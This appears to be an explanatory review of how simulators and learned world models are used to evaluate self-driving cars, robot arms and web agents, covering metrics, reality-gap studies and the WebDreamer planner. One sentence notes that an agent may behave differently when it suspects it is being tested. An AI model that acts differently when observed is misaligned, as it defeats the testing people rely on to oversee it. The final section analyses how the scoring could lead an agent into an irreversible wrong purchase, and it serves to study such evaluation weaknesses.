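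### Scoring the car's own path

Researchers also use displacement errors to compare a car's own planned path with the path a human driver took. These errors can mislead in a similar way to those for forecasts of other road users. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) examined simulated drives by a model called VaVAM. Plans from drives that ended in a collision were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed drives. Adjusting the plans by only centimetres raised the driving score by 16.5 points.

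In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether a planner's departures from an expert's path introduced a new danger. Across 151 unusual scenes, the planner with the lowest ADE (2.44 metres) introduced a new danger in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the planner with the highest (2.62 metres). Because the two ADEs are nearly equal, the result mainly shows that a slightly lower ADE is not evidence of safer driving. Within a single planner's results, larger errors still tended to go with more danger.

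*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates and displacement errors at half-second intervals up to six seconds. These measurements show when a car starts to drift and whether the drift is dangerous.

Another option is to give more weight to errors in difficult moments. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared errors on recorded data with simulated driving scores for 82 variants of a driving model. The best existing measure had a correlation of 0.61 with the driving score, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Two measures that had done well in an earlier, simpler test had correlations of only 0.56 and 0.22.

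Their alternative runs the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. If the outputs vary by u, it multiplies the error by u^γ, where γ sets how much the variation counts, so errors count most where the model is least certain. This raised the correlation to 0.69, and measuring the variation across several separately trained models raised it to 0.80. The method also did well on small robot vehicles in a controlled indoor course. On longer outdoor routes, however, the ordinary average error in steering and speed commands correlated better with the driving score. The weighting would also reduce the contribution of an error when the model is confident but wrong, as Zoox's was.

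## How engineered simulators differ from the real world

Most of the driving scores in these comparisons came from simulators, so they are informative only if simulated driving resembles real driving. Researchers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between what happens in a simulator and in reality under the same conditions.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the real world. A test gives false confidence if the car passes in simulation but would fail on the road, and a false alarm if the reverse is true. The same simulator can produce both because it has several layers, each with its own errors.

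| Layer | Usual model | Often left out | Decision this can spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Rendered images; laser beams traced to the nearest surface | Noise, glare, dirt, spray | Whether to brake for an obstacle |
| Vehicle or robot motion | Equations for mass, motors, steering and tyres | Delays, wear, left-right differences | When to start braking or turning |
| Contact | Rigid shapes with fixed friction | Bending, uneven weight | Where and how hard to grip |
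| Other road users | Replayed recordings or behavioural rules | Reactions to the tested car | Whether to merge into a gap |
| Mix of scenarios | Scenes written by hand or rebuilt from driving and crash records | Rare situations; how common each one is | Whether to release the system |

The review also treats the car's estimate of its own position and its onboard computer as separate parts, which researchers have studied much less than perception. Of the 235 studies, 105 dealt with perception, seven dealt with position estimates, and two modelled computing delays.

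### The same car in simulation and reality

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) separated the effects of sensors from those of vehicle motion. They built a digital copy of a small car and its indoor track, then tested two driving systems. One used lidar to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. The other was a neural network, trained on real images of the track, that converted camera images directly into driving commands.

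The experimenters replaced the simulation with reality in stages. In one setup, a real car drove while receiving simulated sensor data, and in another it received real sensor data with virtual obstacles inserted. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving the track.

| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, real sensors, virtual obstacles | Reality |
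|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator underestimated how often the lidar system would fail. It overestimated the camera network's failures on the familiar track and underestimated them in a new room. The samples are small, so a difference as large as 4 in 8 against 0 in 8 would occur about 8% of the time even if the lidar system's true failure rates were equal. But the pattern across the columns suggests that the simulated sensor data caused the errors, because the camera network matched its real results only when it received real images.

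Another test supports this explanation for the lidar system. When the experimenters gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

The simulated car also turned too tightly. Averaged over several steering settings, its turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 to the right. This error did little harm on the obstacle course, probably because the controller kept measuring the car's position and correcting its path. A full-size car at road speed has less time to correct, so the result doesn't show that errors in vehicle motion are harmless on the road.

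### Artificial rain

Some test facilities simulate rain by spraying water from overhead nozzles. This exposes real sensors to real drops, but the spray can still differ from natural rain. Testers usually describe the spray by its nominal intensity in millimetres per hour.

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, 2026) measured one facility's "drizzle" setting at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They estimated the natural rainfall rate that each of six paths through the area best represented, giving more weight to points where the drops resembled real rain. The estimates ranged from 5.5 to 13.2 mm/h.

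The drops also differed from those in real rain. In more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain, larger drops generally fell faster. The spray contained many small, slow drops, and at some points drop size and speed were only weakly related. Drops scatter and block a lidar's light, so these differences can affect its readings. On the two wettest paths, lidar readings from a dummy 20 metres away were near or below the bottom of the range recorded in comparable real rain. On the path with the most realistic drops, the lidar detected more points on the dummy than it did in real rain. Sensor readings could therefore be unrealistic even when the spray had the right intensity or realistic drops.

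Xia and colleagues also cite measurements from CARISSMA, a German test centre, where artificial rain set to 50 mm/h averaged only 31.2 mm/h. A company that approved a car for 50 mm/h after it passed that test would be allowing the car to drive in rain 60% heavier than the rain in the test.

### Ranking robots in simulation

Robots that handle objects depend heavily on contact. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) lists some of the difficulties of simulating it: an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and cables and packaging deform in ways that simple models cannot fully capture.

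In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a simulator could be useful without modelling all this exactly. Their simulator, SIMPLER, copies two common robot set-ups for tasks such as picking up a can and opening a drawer. It uses mostly rigid objects, with friction and density based on typical materials. They took policies trained on real data and ran them in both SIMPLER and the real world, for about 1,500 trials in total.

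They measured how well SIMPLER ranked the policies with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For N policies with real success rates R,

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping policies that succeed 80% and 78% of the time therefore adds little, while swapping policies that succeed 80% and 30% of the time adds a lot. Across three kinds of task, SIMPLER's average MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the policies by how closely their actions matched recorded demonstrations gave a much worse 0.375.

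An error that lowers every policy's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. If a slippery simulated gripper cuts three policies' success rates from 80%, 60% and 40% to 50%, 30% and 10%, the order is still correct. When Li and colleagues varied the can's mass and the friction of the gripper and drawers, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the rankings remained reliable. Even in the best version of the drawer test, simulated and real success rates differed by 13.6 percentage points. A developer may need only the ranking to choose between two policies, but needs the actual success rate to decide whether a robot is reliable enough to sell.

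A simulator ranks policies incorrectly when an error affects some of them much more than others. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded at one task with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's appearance, and Li and colleagues confirmed this difference by covering a real arm in gift wrap. *AutoEval* (2025) found a similar problem with a newer policy, which usually succeeded at putting a toy eggplant in a sink in reality but did very badly at it in SIMPLER.

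*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested three simulators with five newer policies, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation with reality was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. The real robot was not one of the two that SIMPLER was built to copy, which may partly explain SIMPLER's low score. The order of the three simulators is uncertain because each policy had only about 45 real runs under each type of change, and with five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.1.

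The same study compared how much different changes reduced performance. Real robots struggled most with unfamiliar objects, and REALM reproduced this. In VLA-Arena, rearranging the scene reduced performance the most, so a developer relying on VLA-Arena might work on the wrong weakness.

### Recorded and reactive traffic

Replaying recorded traffic, as Bouzidi and colleagues did, is an easy way to make the traffic in a simulator realistic. It works only while the tested car drives almost exactly like the car that made the recording.

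Suppose the original car and another car 15 metres behind it were both travelling at 50 km/h. If the tested car travels at 40 km/h instead, the replayed car behind it gains 2.8 metres every second and hits it after 5.4 seconds. A real driver would probably have slowed down, so this collision is a false alarm.

Replay can also create false confidence. If the recording shows a driver braking to let the original car merge, the replayed driver will brake at the same moment whatever the tested car does, even if it merges without signalling. The test therefore can't show whether the tested car merges safely.

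Reactive traffic models set each simulated driver's next action based on the current situation. For example, a rule might make a driver brake whenever the gap ahead falls below two seconds. Engineers can adjust such rules until the simulated traffic matches measured speeds and distances, or they can train a model to imitate recorded drivers. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found 29 studies that tried to narrow the reality gap by modelling traffic behaviour, including seven that used learned models and five that calibrated existing models.

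Reactive driver models make it possible to test merging, but their reactions are predictions too. If every simulated driver brakes promptly, cutting in will look safe, and a policy trained in that traffic may learn to do it. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few examples of how people respond to a car that drives unusually, so a model trained to imitate them can match the average speed and spacing of real traffic and still get these responses wrong.

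### The mix of scenarios

Even if every individual scene is realistic, the wrong mix can lead a company to choose the wrong system. Suppose two systems have these crash rates in emergencies:

| System | On ice | On dry roads | Test with half the emergencies on ice | Real driving with 1% on ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 0.20% |
| B | 4% | 0.2% | 2.10% | 0.24% |

System B looks much safer in the test, but System A would crash less often on the road. Testers have good reason to include many icy roads, because they will find the most failures there. To estimate the real crash rate, they have to weight each result by how often the situation occurs on real roads, but weighting cannot correct for situations the test left out.

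### Fitting the simulator to real data

System identification means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches real measurements. Li and colleagues used it to set the stiffness and damping of the robot's joints in SIMPLER. These settings affect how closely the arm follows commands.

They started with recordings of the commands sent to a real arm and the gripper positions that followed. They sent the same commands to the simulated arm, from the same starting position and without correcting it along the way. They then calculated

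loss = (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ + average rotation error

where xₜ and x′ₜ are the real and simulated gripper positions at step t, and T is the number of steps. A search program tried different values of stiffness and damping to reduce this loss. After each of the first two rounds, it searched a narrower range starting from the best values so far.

When the simulated arm replayed a successful grasp, it missed the can before the parameters were fitted and picked it up afterwards. The fitted parameters had a loss of 0.131 and an MMRV of 0.031. Two deliberately altered settings had losses of 0.267 and 0.432, and MMRVs of 0.070 and 0.100.

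Fitting a simulator to real measurements can also hide an error. Suppose a car's real brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, but the simulator's respond instantly. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 1.0, the real car needs 12.6 metres to stop from 50 km/h. Engineers can make the simulator match this distance by lowering its friction coefficient to 0.78. The simulated car will then stop 0.7 metres too early from 30 km/h and 5.6 metres too late from 100 km/h, because the wrong parameter is compensating for the missing delay. Tests at several speeds would reveal the error.

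Sometimes no parameter value will make a simulator match the real system. The simulated model car turned equally well in both directions, so changing a single steering setting could not have reproduced a real car that turned more sharply to the right. The data may also contain too little information to determine a parameter's value. For example, recordings of gentle braking reveal little about maximum friction, because the tyres never come close to sliding.

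Developers can also adapt the policy to the simulator. *A Practical Recipe* gave policies a little extra training on simulated demonstrations before testing them in REALM, which raised the average rank correlation with reality from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse at showing which changes would hurt a policy's performance than with no extra training, apparently because the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks. If the real robot uses the original policy, the test also scores a slightly different policy from the one the robot runs.

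### Training over randomised parameters

Domain randomisation trains a policy to cope with many possible values of uncertain parameters, such as friction, mass or lighting. Developers choose a range for each parameter, and the program draws a value from every range at the start of each simulated run. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average score over many runs, so a policy that works at only one friction value will score badly.

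For example, a car at 50 km/h with no brake delay needs 9.8 metres to stop when friction is 1.0 and 15.1 metres when it is 0.65. A policy that trains over this range and can't detect the friction has to start braking at least 15.1 metres from an obstacle to stop in time on every road. Extending the range down to 0.2, to include ice, raises the distance to 49 metres, which is far too cautious for a dry road. A policy that can estimate friction from the car's response to light braking could avoid much of this excess caution.

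Training for the best average score doesn't guarantee safety across the whole range either. If icy roads are rare in training and early braking is penalised, the policy may score best by braking late and sometimes colliding on ice. Randomisation also doesn't directly protect against errors developers did not think to vary, such as a missing brake delay.

Li and colleagues cite earlier successes with walking robots and robotic hands. More recently, World Labs reported that robots had learned complex manipulation tasks without real-world training data. Its system rebuilds a real task in simulation, then varies the objects, clutter, physics and camera position.

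Randomisation worked less well for testing policies. Li and colleagues compared SIMPLER's usual scenes, which match the real ones, with an average over scenes with randomised lighting, backgrounds and textures. The average MMRV was 0.056 for the matched scenes and 0.143 for the randomised ones. The difference was much larger on the drawer tasks, at 0.027 against 0.235. Some policies are more sensitive than others to unfamiliar images, and the randomised scenes looked less like the real ones, so those policies' scores fell more in the randomised scenes than in the real world.

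### When more fidelity helps

A more realistic simulator is often more useful. Matching the arm's movements improved SIMPLER's rankings, and real camera images corrected the false results for the model car. *A Practical Recipe* also argues that a simulator's overall fidelity matters more than using the exact object. In one REALM task, replacing a banana with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog, changed the policies' success rates but not their order. This supports the claim about objects, at least for that task. The evidence that overall fidelity matters is weaker, because the three simulators differ in many ways besides realism. VLA-Arena, which had a lower average score than REALM, still ranked the policies perfectly when the researchers changed the wording of the instructions.

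Improving only part of a simulator can make it worse. Li and colleagues tested this on the drawer tasks by adding realistic elements in different combinations.

| Realistic elements | MMRV | Difference between simulated and real success rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 27.2 points |
| Background | 0.087 | 19.8 points |
| Background and drawer | 0.142 | 25.3 points |
| Drawer and robot | 0.087 | 32.8 points |
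| Background, drawer and robot | 0.050 | 13.6 points |

The results suggest that policies perform badly when parts of the image don't match each other. The test used only three policies, so a single swap in the ranking could explain the changes in MMRV, but the success rates show a similar pattern.

Extra detail also takes time to compute, and the results with the forecasting network LaneGCN showed that slow predictions can make driving worse. The added detail may bring little benefit, since precise values for the can's mass and friction made little difference to SIMPLER's rankings.

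Little evidence shows which details matter in driving simulators. The review by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues sorted most measurements into four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported measurements from more than one group, and only three covered all four. A study that measures only image quality can't show whether more realistic images affect when the car brakes or whether it passes the test.

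## Learned simulators: generated video and language models

A world model replaces some or all of an engineered simulator's layers with a neural network trained on recordings. It can generate scenes that nobody has built by hand, but it has no friction coefficient for engineers to look up.

### From recorded video to a simulator

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes how to build such a simulator for robots. The training data are recordings that pair each video frame with the command the robot was carrying out. A program compresses each frame into a smaller set of numbers and adds random noise. The network receives the noisy frame, some earlier frames and the commands, and is trained to remove the noise. Since one starting image can lead to many futures, the commands help narrow down which one the network should recover. They add little when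 the earlier frames already show what is coming, as when a car is halfway round a bend. This may be one reason why actions have almost no effect on some trained models' predictions.

To simulate a robot, the network starts from one real image. The policy receives the image and issues commands, and the network turns pure noise into the frames that should follow. The policy then responds to those frames, and the cycle repeats. Quevedo and colleagues generate frames in blocks to save time and slow the build-up of errors. At the end of each rollout, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judges whether the robot completed its task. The share of rollouts it judges successful is the policy's estimated success rate.

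Errors can come from the judge as well as from the generated video. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives examples in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated videos as successes or near-successes although the scene had hardly changed.

The format of the commands also affects accuracy. Quevedo and colleagues tested this with blocks moving on a grid. Encoding the blocks' velocities with a language model worked for one block, but with three blocks the simulation lost precision over long rollouts. Giving the network the raw numbers kept the simulation accurate, so the researchers used raw numbers for the robots.

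### The Waymo World Model

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, applies this approach to driving. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so the company's driving software receives both types of input.

Engineers can control a scene by specifying the car's movements, by rearranging the roads, traffic signals and other road users, or by describing what they want in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

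The Waymo World Model can replay a real drive with a different decision, for instance to test whether a car that yielded could safely have gone first. Older methods reconstruct a 3D scene from the recording, and their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. The Waymo World Model generates the missing views. But in this example it also has to predict whether the other driver would have braked, and that prediction can't be checked against the recording because the Waymo car yielded.

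The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The demonstrations show that the model can generate convincing scenes, but not how often a car that passes a test in a generated scene would also pass it on the road.

### When the simulator is the unproven part

In a conventional simulated test, developers run an untested policy in a simulator they have already validated. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) argues that generative world models don't meet this condition, because the simulator is itself a learned system whose reliability nobody has established.

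Part of the problem is the training data. A driving world model learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and the action a. It learns this from actions that human drivers chose. A policy under test may choose other actions, for which the model has to extrapolate. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap, and it is the simulation lemma's coverage condition applied to testing. The gap is especially problematic for safety tests because a dangerous policy is likely to take actions that human drivers rarely take, for which the model has the least data.

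Under one proposal, a world model must meet the requirements of each of five levels before moving to the next, and developers should count its results as safety evidence only at the top level.

| Level | What developers may claim | Evidence required | Tested on Vista and Epona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Generation quality | Only that the video looks plausible | Measures of visual quality and steadiness over time | Yes |
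| L1: Action-robust | Different actions produce correspondingly different results | Rollouts that vary systematically with the commands | Yes |
| L2: Envelope-declared | Reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time | Checks against real behaviour, a limit on drift, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs | Drift only |
| L3: Failure-attributable | Developers can tell simulator failures from policy failures | Known signs of failure outside the stated conditions, and a method for assigning the cause | No |
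| L4: Verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality | A measured correlation with real outcomes | No |

Vista (2024) and Epona (2025) are openly available driving world models that accept a commanded path. Oefinger and colleagues scored 400 clips generated by each model, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or coming to a stop. A separate network estimated the manoeuvre and path in each clip. On real clips, this network's path estimates were off by 0.77 metres on average, and it identified about 94% of manoeuvres correctly.

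| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Version more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Clips showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Clips ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest time with average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

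Fréchet Video Distance measures how much generated videos differ statistically from real ones. Vista scored better than Epona on both versions of this metric, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A developer who chose between the two simulators on visual quality would have picked the one that responded less accurately to the car's actions.

Neither model followed commands well, and both were poor at starting and stopping. They passed L1 because it only requires a model to do clearly better than chance, which is one in eight. Vista exceeded the 1.8-metre limit, half the width of a US lane, after 1.6 seconds. That is less time than a car braking from 50 km/h on the wet road in the earlier example takes to stop, which is about 2.2 seconds.

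The reversal between the two models shows that a model with better visual quality can respond less accurately to actions, but a comparison of two models can't show how often this happens. Epona scored slightly better on a third L0 measure, which compares the realism of the car's movements instead of the images. The comparison was also uneven, since the Vista clips came from an earlier benchmark and the team generated the Epona clips with its own adapter. The drift test compared each path with the command, not with how a real car would have moved, so it doesn't establish that either model's physics is correct for any length of time.

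Oefinger and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that the ladder's five levels are sufficient, distinct and in the right order. No general method exists for declaring a world model's training conditions and reliably detecting inputs outside them. L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce.

They also say that the gap between a generative world model and reality cannot be measured, because no recording exists of the futures it generates. This is true of an individual scene, such as the encounter with the elephant. But L4 itself requires developers to measure how well simulated results match real ones, and robotics researchers have begun to do this by running the same policies in simulation and in the real world.

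### Agreement with real robots

Quevedo and colleagues first compared their world model with an engineered simulator. The world model ranked policies correctly but underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. A developer who used it to choose among many policies could therefore favour unfamiliar behaviour, which is another form of the optimizer's curse.

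*WorldGym*, by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, describes a later version of the project that tested policies built for real robots. It needed only a starting image from the real robot. The policies' simulated success rates correlated strongly with their real ones, at 0.78 according to the *WorldGym* page on the summary site Paper Notes. Generating realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

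In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind tested a larger system based on its Veo 2 video generator. The team trained Veo further on robot recordings so that it predicts what four cameras would show as a two-armed robot moves through a planned series of poses. They compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy. The simulator ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes.

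The team also used an image editor to change the scenes, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted which changes would reduce performance most, and the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones. This figure comes from only a handful of conditions. The predicted success rates were also too low, the rollouts lasted just eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

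Errors like these do less harm when a simulator is used to find dangers. In one generated scene, a robot told "Quick, grab the red block!" touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team reproduced both behaviours with real robots and props. Developers can check a simulated failure this way before acting on it, but they have nothing to check if the simulator finds no failures.

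Some 2026 results are much stronger. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between the scores of eight policies in its world model and their places on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.983 for six policies, each evaluated in the same 90 sessions. In the second test, however, the world model received each policy's full action sequence in advance, so the policies never responded to generated images. The test therefore could not show whether flaws in those images would have changed the policies' behaviour.

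In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let five policies respond to seven world models on 20 tasks and compared the results with those from RoboTwin, an engineered simulator used as the reference. For each task, they calculated the correlation between the policies' success rates in the world model and in RoboTwin, then averaged over tasks. The best world model had an average correlation of 0.597, and the other six were between −0.31 and 0.26. Running RoboTwin a second time from the same starting scenes gave 0.942, so chance variation in the reference explains little of the world models' lower correlations.

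The low scores don't directly contradict the high ones, because the world models differed and three of the five policies were versions of the same one, trained on different amounts of data. Similar policies are harder to rank than very different ones. But the contrast shows that a correlation measured on one set of policies may not hold for another. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

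Zhang, Tang and colleagues also examined why and where the policies failed. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer relying on DreamDojo would have worked on placing when the main problem was grasping.

The world models were also poor at predicting how small changes to a scene affect success. The team found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply from one scene to the other. In 95% of comparisons, the world models predicted too small a difference. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the reference simulator. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.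 Selecting pairs with large differences makes underestimates more likely, but it doesn't explain why four models predicted an improvement.

### A high correlation with the wrong success rates

Success rates can be wrong even when the correlation is near-perfect or the ranking is correct. L4 of the ladder therefore needs a limit on the size of the error, as well as a correlation, if developers want to use the success rate itself.

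*DreamTrue* (2026) shows how such an error can arise. It compared predicted and reference success rates for four policies across three tasks, each with an easy and a hard setting. For the baseline world model, the line of best fit was

predicted rate = 0.919 × reference rate + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while the estimate for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would be almost right. The error was largest for bad policies because the baseline often showed a failed grasp as a success. DreamTrue's model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

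Some world models overestimate success, probably in part because robot recordings contain many more successful demonstrations than failures. *ProWorld* (2026) added simulated failures to the training data, which reduced the number of false successes in its tests. But the Google DeepMind simulator underestimated success, so developers have to measure the error of the world model they use instead of applying a standard correction.

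### Planning with generated video

World models can also help a robot choose its next action. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested this with a planner that proposes several action sequences, generates a video of each one's predicted outcome, and picks or revises a plan. All the tests ran in engineered simulators.

The benefits depended on the task. When an agent had to identify a partly hidden object, adding the best world model raised accuracy from 50.3% to 64.8%. On a navigation task, the best result rose from 35.4% to 46.5%. For a robot arm, success rose only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 runs. A weaker policy for the arm improved from 24% to 44.7%, about the same rate as the stronger policy achieved without a world model. Predicting how a view changes as a camera moves is easier than predicting what happens when a gripper touches an object.

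Visual quality again predicted usefulness poorly. Commercial and open video generators produced attractive clips from written instructions but offered little fine control over movement. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained several of them further on records of actions and the images that followed. For one large model, Wan2.1, this raised the success rate from 58.3% to 62.6% on recognition and from 38.2% to 45.1% on navigation, but a smaller version of its successor hardly improved.

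They conclude that control matters more than visual quality. They measure control by how closely the predicted images match what the agent would really see after an action. This measure reflects general accuracy as well as how well the model follows commands, so the evidence doesn't fully separate the two.

### Predicting what a click will do

Software agents carry out tasks on websites and computers through actions such as clicking, typing commands and calling other programs. A language model can simulate these actions by describing what would happen next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the agent's latest action and everything before it.

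*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a web agent called WebDreamer. A language model first lists plausible actions and removes irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change. It can then propose a further action and describe that result. A language model scores each simulated sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several scores for each action and carries out the action with the highest average.

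In one WebDreamer example, an agent on a shopping site can open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. WebDreamer simulates two steps for each option and clicks on "Electronics", which gets the highest score, 0.8. It then observes the real page and plans again.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks. The reactive agent picks each action without simulating it.

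| Simulator | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Small general model | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Same model trained on web pages | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |

A good simulator helped on all three benchmarks, but a weak one was slightly worse than none on two of them. The gains were modest in absolute terms. On Mind2Web-Live, the agent completed five more of the 104 tasks with GPT-4o as its simulator than with no simulator. Gu and colleagues also found that simulating just one step ahead worked best, as would be expected if errors compound with each step.

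### How accurate are language models as simulators?

An early test used text games, in which a program keeps an exact record of every object. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, asked GPT-4 to predict the game's state after each action and found it unreliable. According to *RLVR-World* (2025), GPT-4 was right 73.9% of the time when the action changed nothing but only 51.6% of the time when it changed something. If errors were independent, GPT-4 would simulate five state-changing actions in a row without error less than 4% of the time.

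*RLVR-World* then trained a much smaller model by rewarding it for correct predictions. Compared with ordinary training on examples, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points when nothing changed and 8.9 points when something did. The small model's overall accuracy rivalled GPT-4's, but it was still worse than GPT-4 at predicting changes. Overall accuracy is therefore misleading for planning, since an agent usually acts to change something.

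GPT-4 is now several generations old. More recent work has moved towards measuring how simulation errors affect decisions. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) measures how often an agent picks the same action from a predicted screen as from the real one. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) separates a simulator's fidelity from its utility, measured as the agent's total reward divided by its total reward with a perfect simulator. Both measures directly address the difference between harmless and harmful errors, but each result applies only to the agent and tasks tested.

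Software is also hard to simulate because much of its state is invisible. For example, two identical screens can respond differently to the same click if the user's session has expired on one of them. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests whether simulators predict outcomes that depend on such hidden information. It scores the meaning of the outcome separately from visual similarity, since a screen that says "Saved" can look almost the same as one that says "Not saved". *GUI-CC* (2026) feeds predicted screens back into the simulator and checks whether a sequence of actions that works on a real phone also works there, and whether agents make progress or get stuck in loops.

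### Simulated tools and users

Developers can also use a language model to replace the software that an agent works with. Qwen-AgentWorld simulates seven kinds of environment, including web search, a command line, an Android phone and tools that return files or database records. An agent can practise in these simulations without affecting real accounts. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, explains that tool calls often change state that the agent can't observe, so predicting the result before making a call is especially useful.

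The simulator has to keep track of that hidden state as well. If an agent deletes a customer record and the simulated database later returns it, the agent may learn that deletion has no effect. A language model can also play the customer, but its replies are predictions. If simulated customers explain their problems more clearly than real ones, an agent will perform better in testing than it will with real customers.

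An agent may also behave differently if it suspects that its surroundings are simulated, so its behaviour in the test may not match how it behaves in real use.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Simulation is most valuable when an agent can't reverse its actions. Some web agents search by trying an action on the real site, looking at the result and going back if it didn't help. On VisualWebArena, whose websites experimenters can reset, this method completed 26.2% of tasks, compared with WebDreamer's 23.6%. It was also slower, averaging 749 seconds on the classified-advertising site against WebDreamer's 184. On a live site, nobody can reset the page after the agent has submitted an order or sent a message. WebDreamer compares alternatives in simulation, so it doesn't have to submit an order to predict the result.

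However, the action the agent finally takes is real, and if the prediction was wrong, the agent may see the result too late to undo it. The simulator is also likely to have the least experience of the actions that are hardest to undo. Gu and colleagues trained their web simulator on 3.1 million interactions, which a program collected by clicking, typing and hovering more or less at random. Random clicking probably seldom completes a purchase, and the researchers also filtered out potentially harmful data.

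WebDreamer's scoring can add to the danger because it gives an incorrect outcome a score of 0, whether the agent has opened a useless page or bought the wrong item. Suppose one action is certain to keep the agent on track, which scores 0.5, while another has a 60% chance of completing the task, which scores 1, and a 40% chance of buying the wrong item. The second action has an expected score of 0.6, so WebDreamer would choose it even if its predictions were perfect. If a wrong purchase scored −10 instead, the second action's expected score would fall to −3.4, and the agent would take the safer action.

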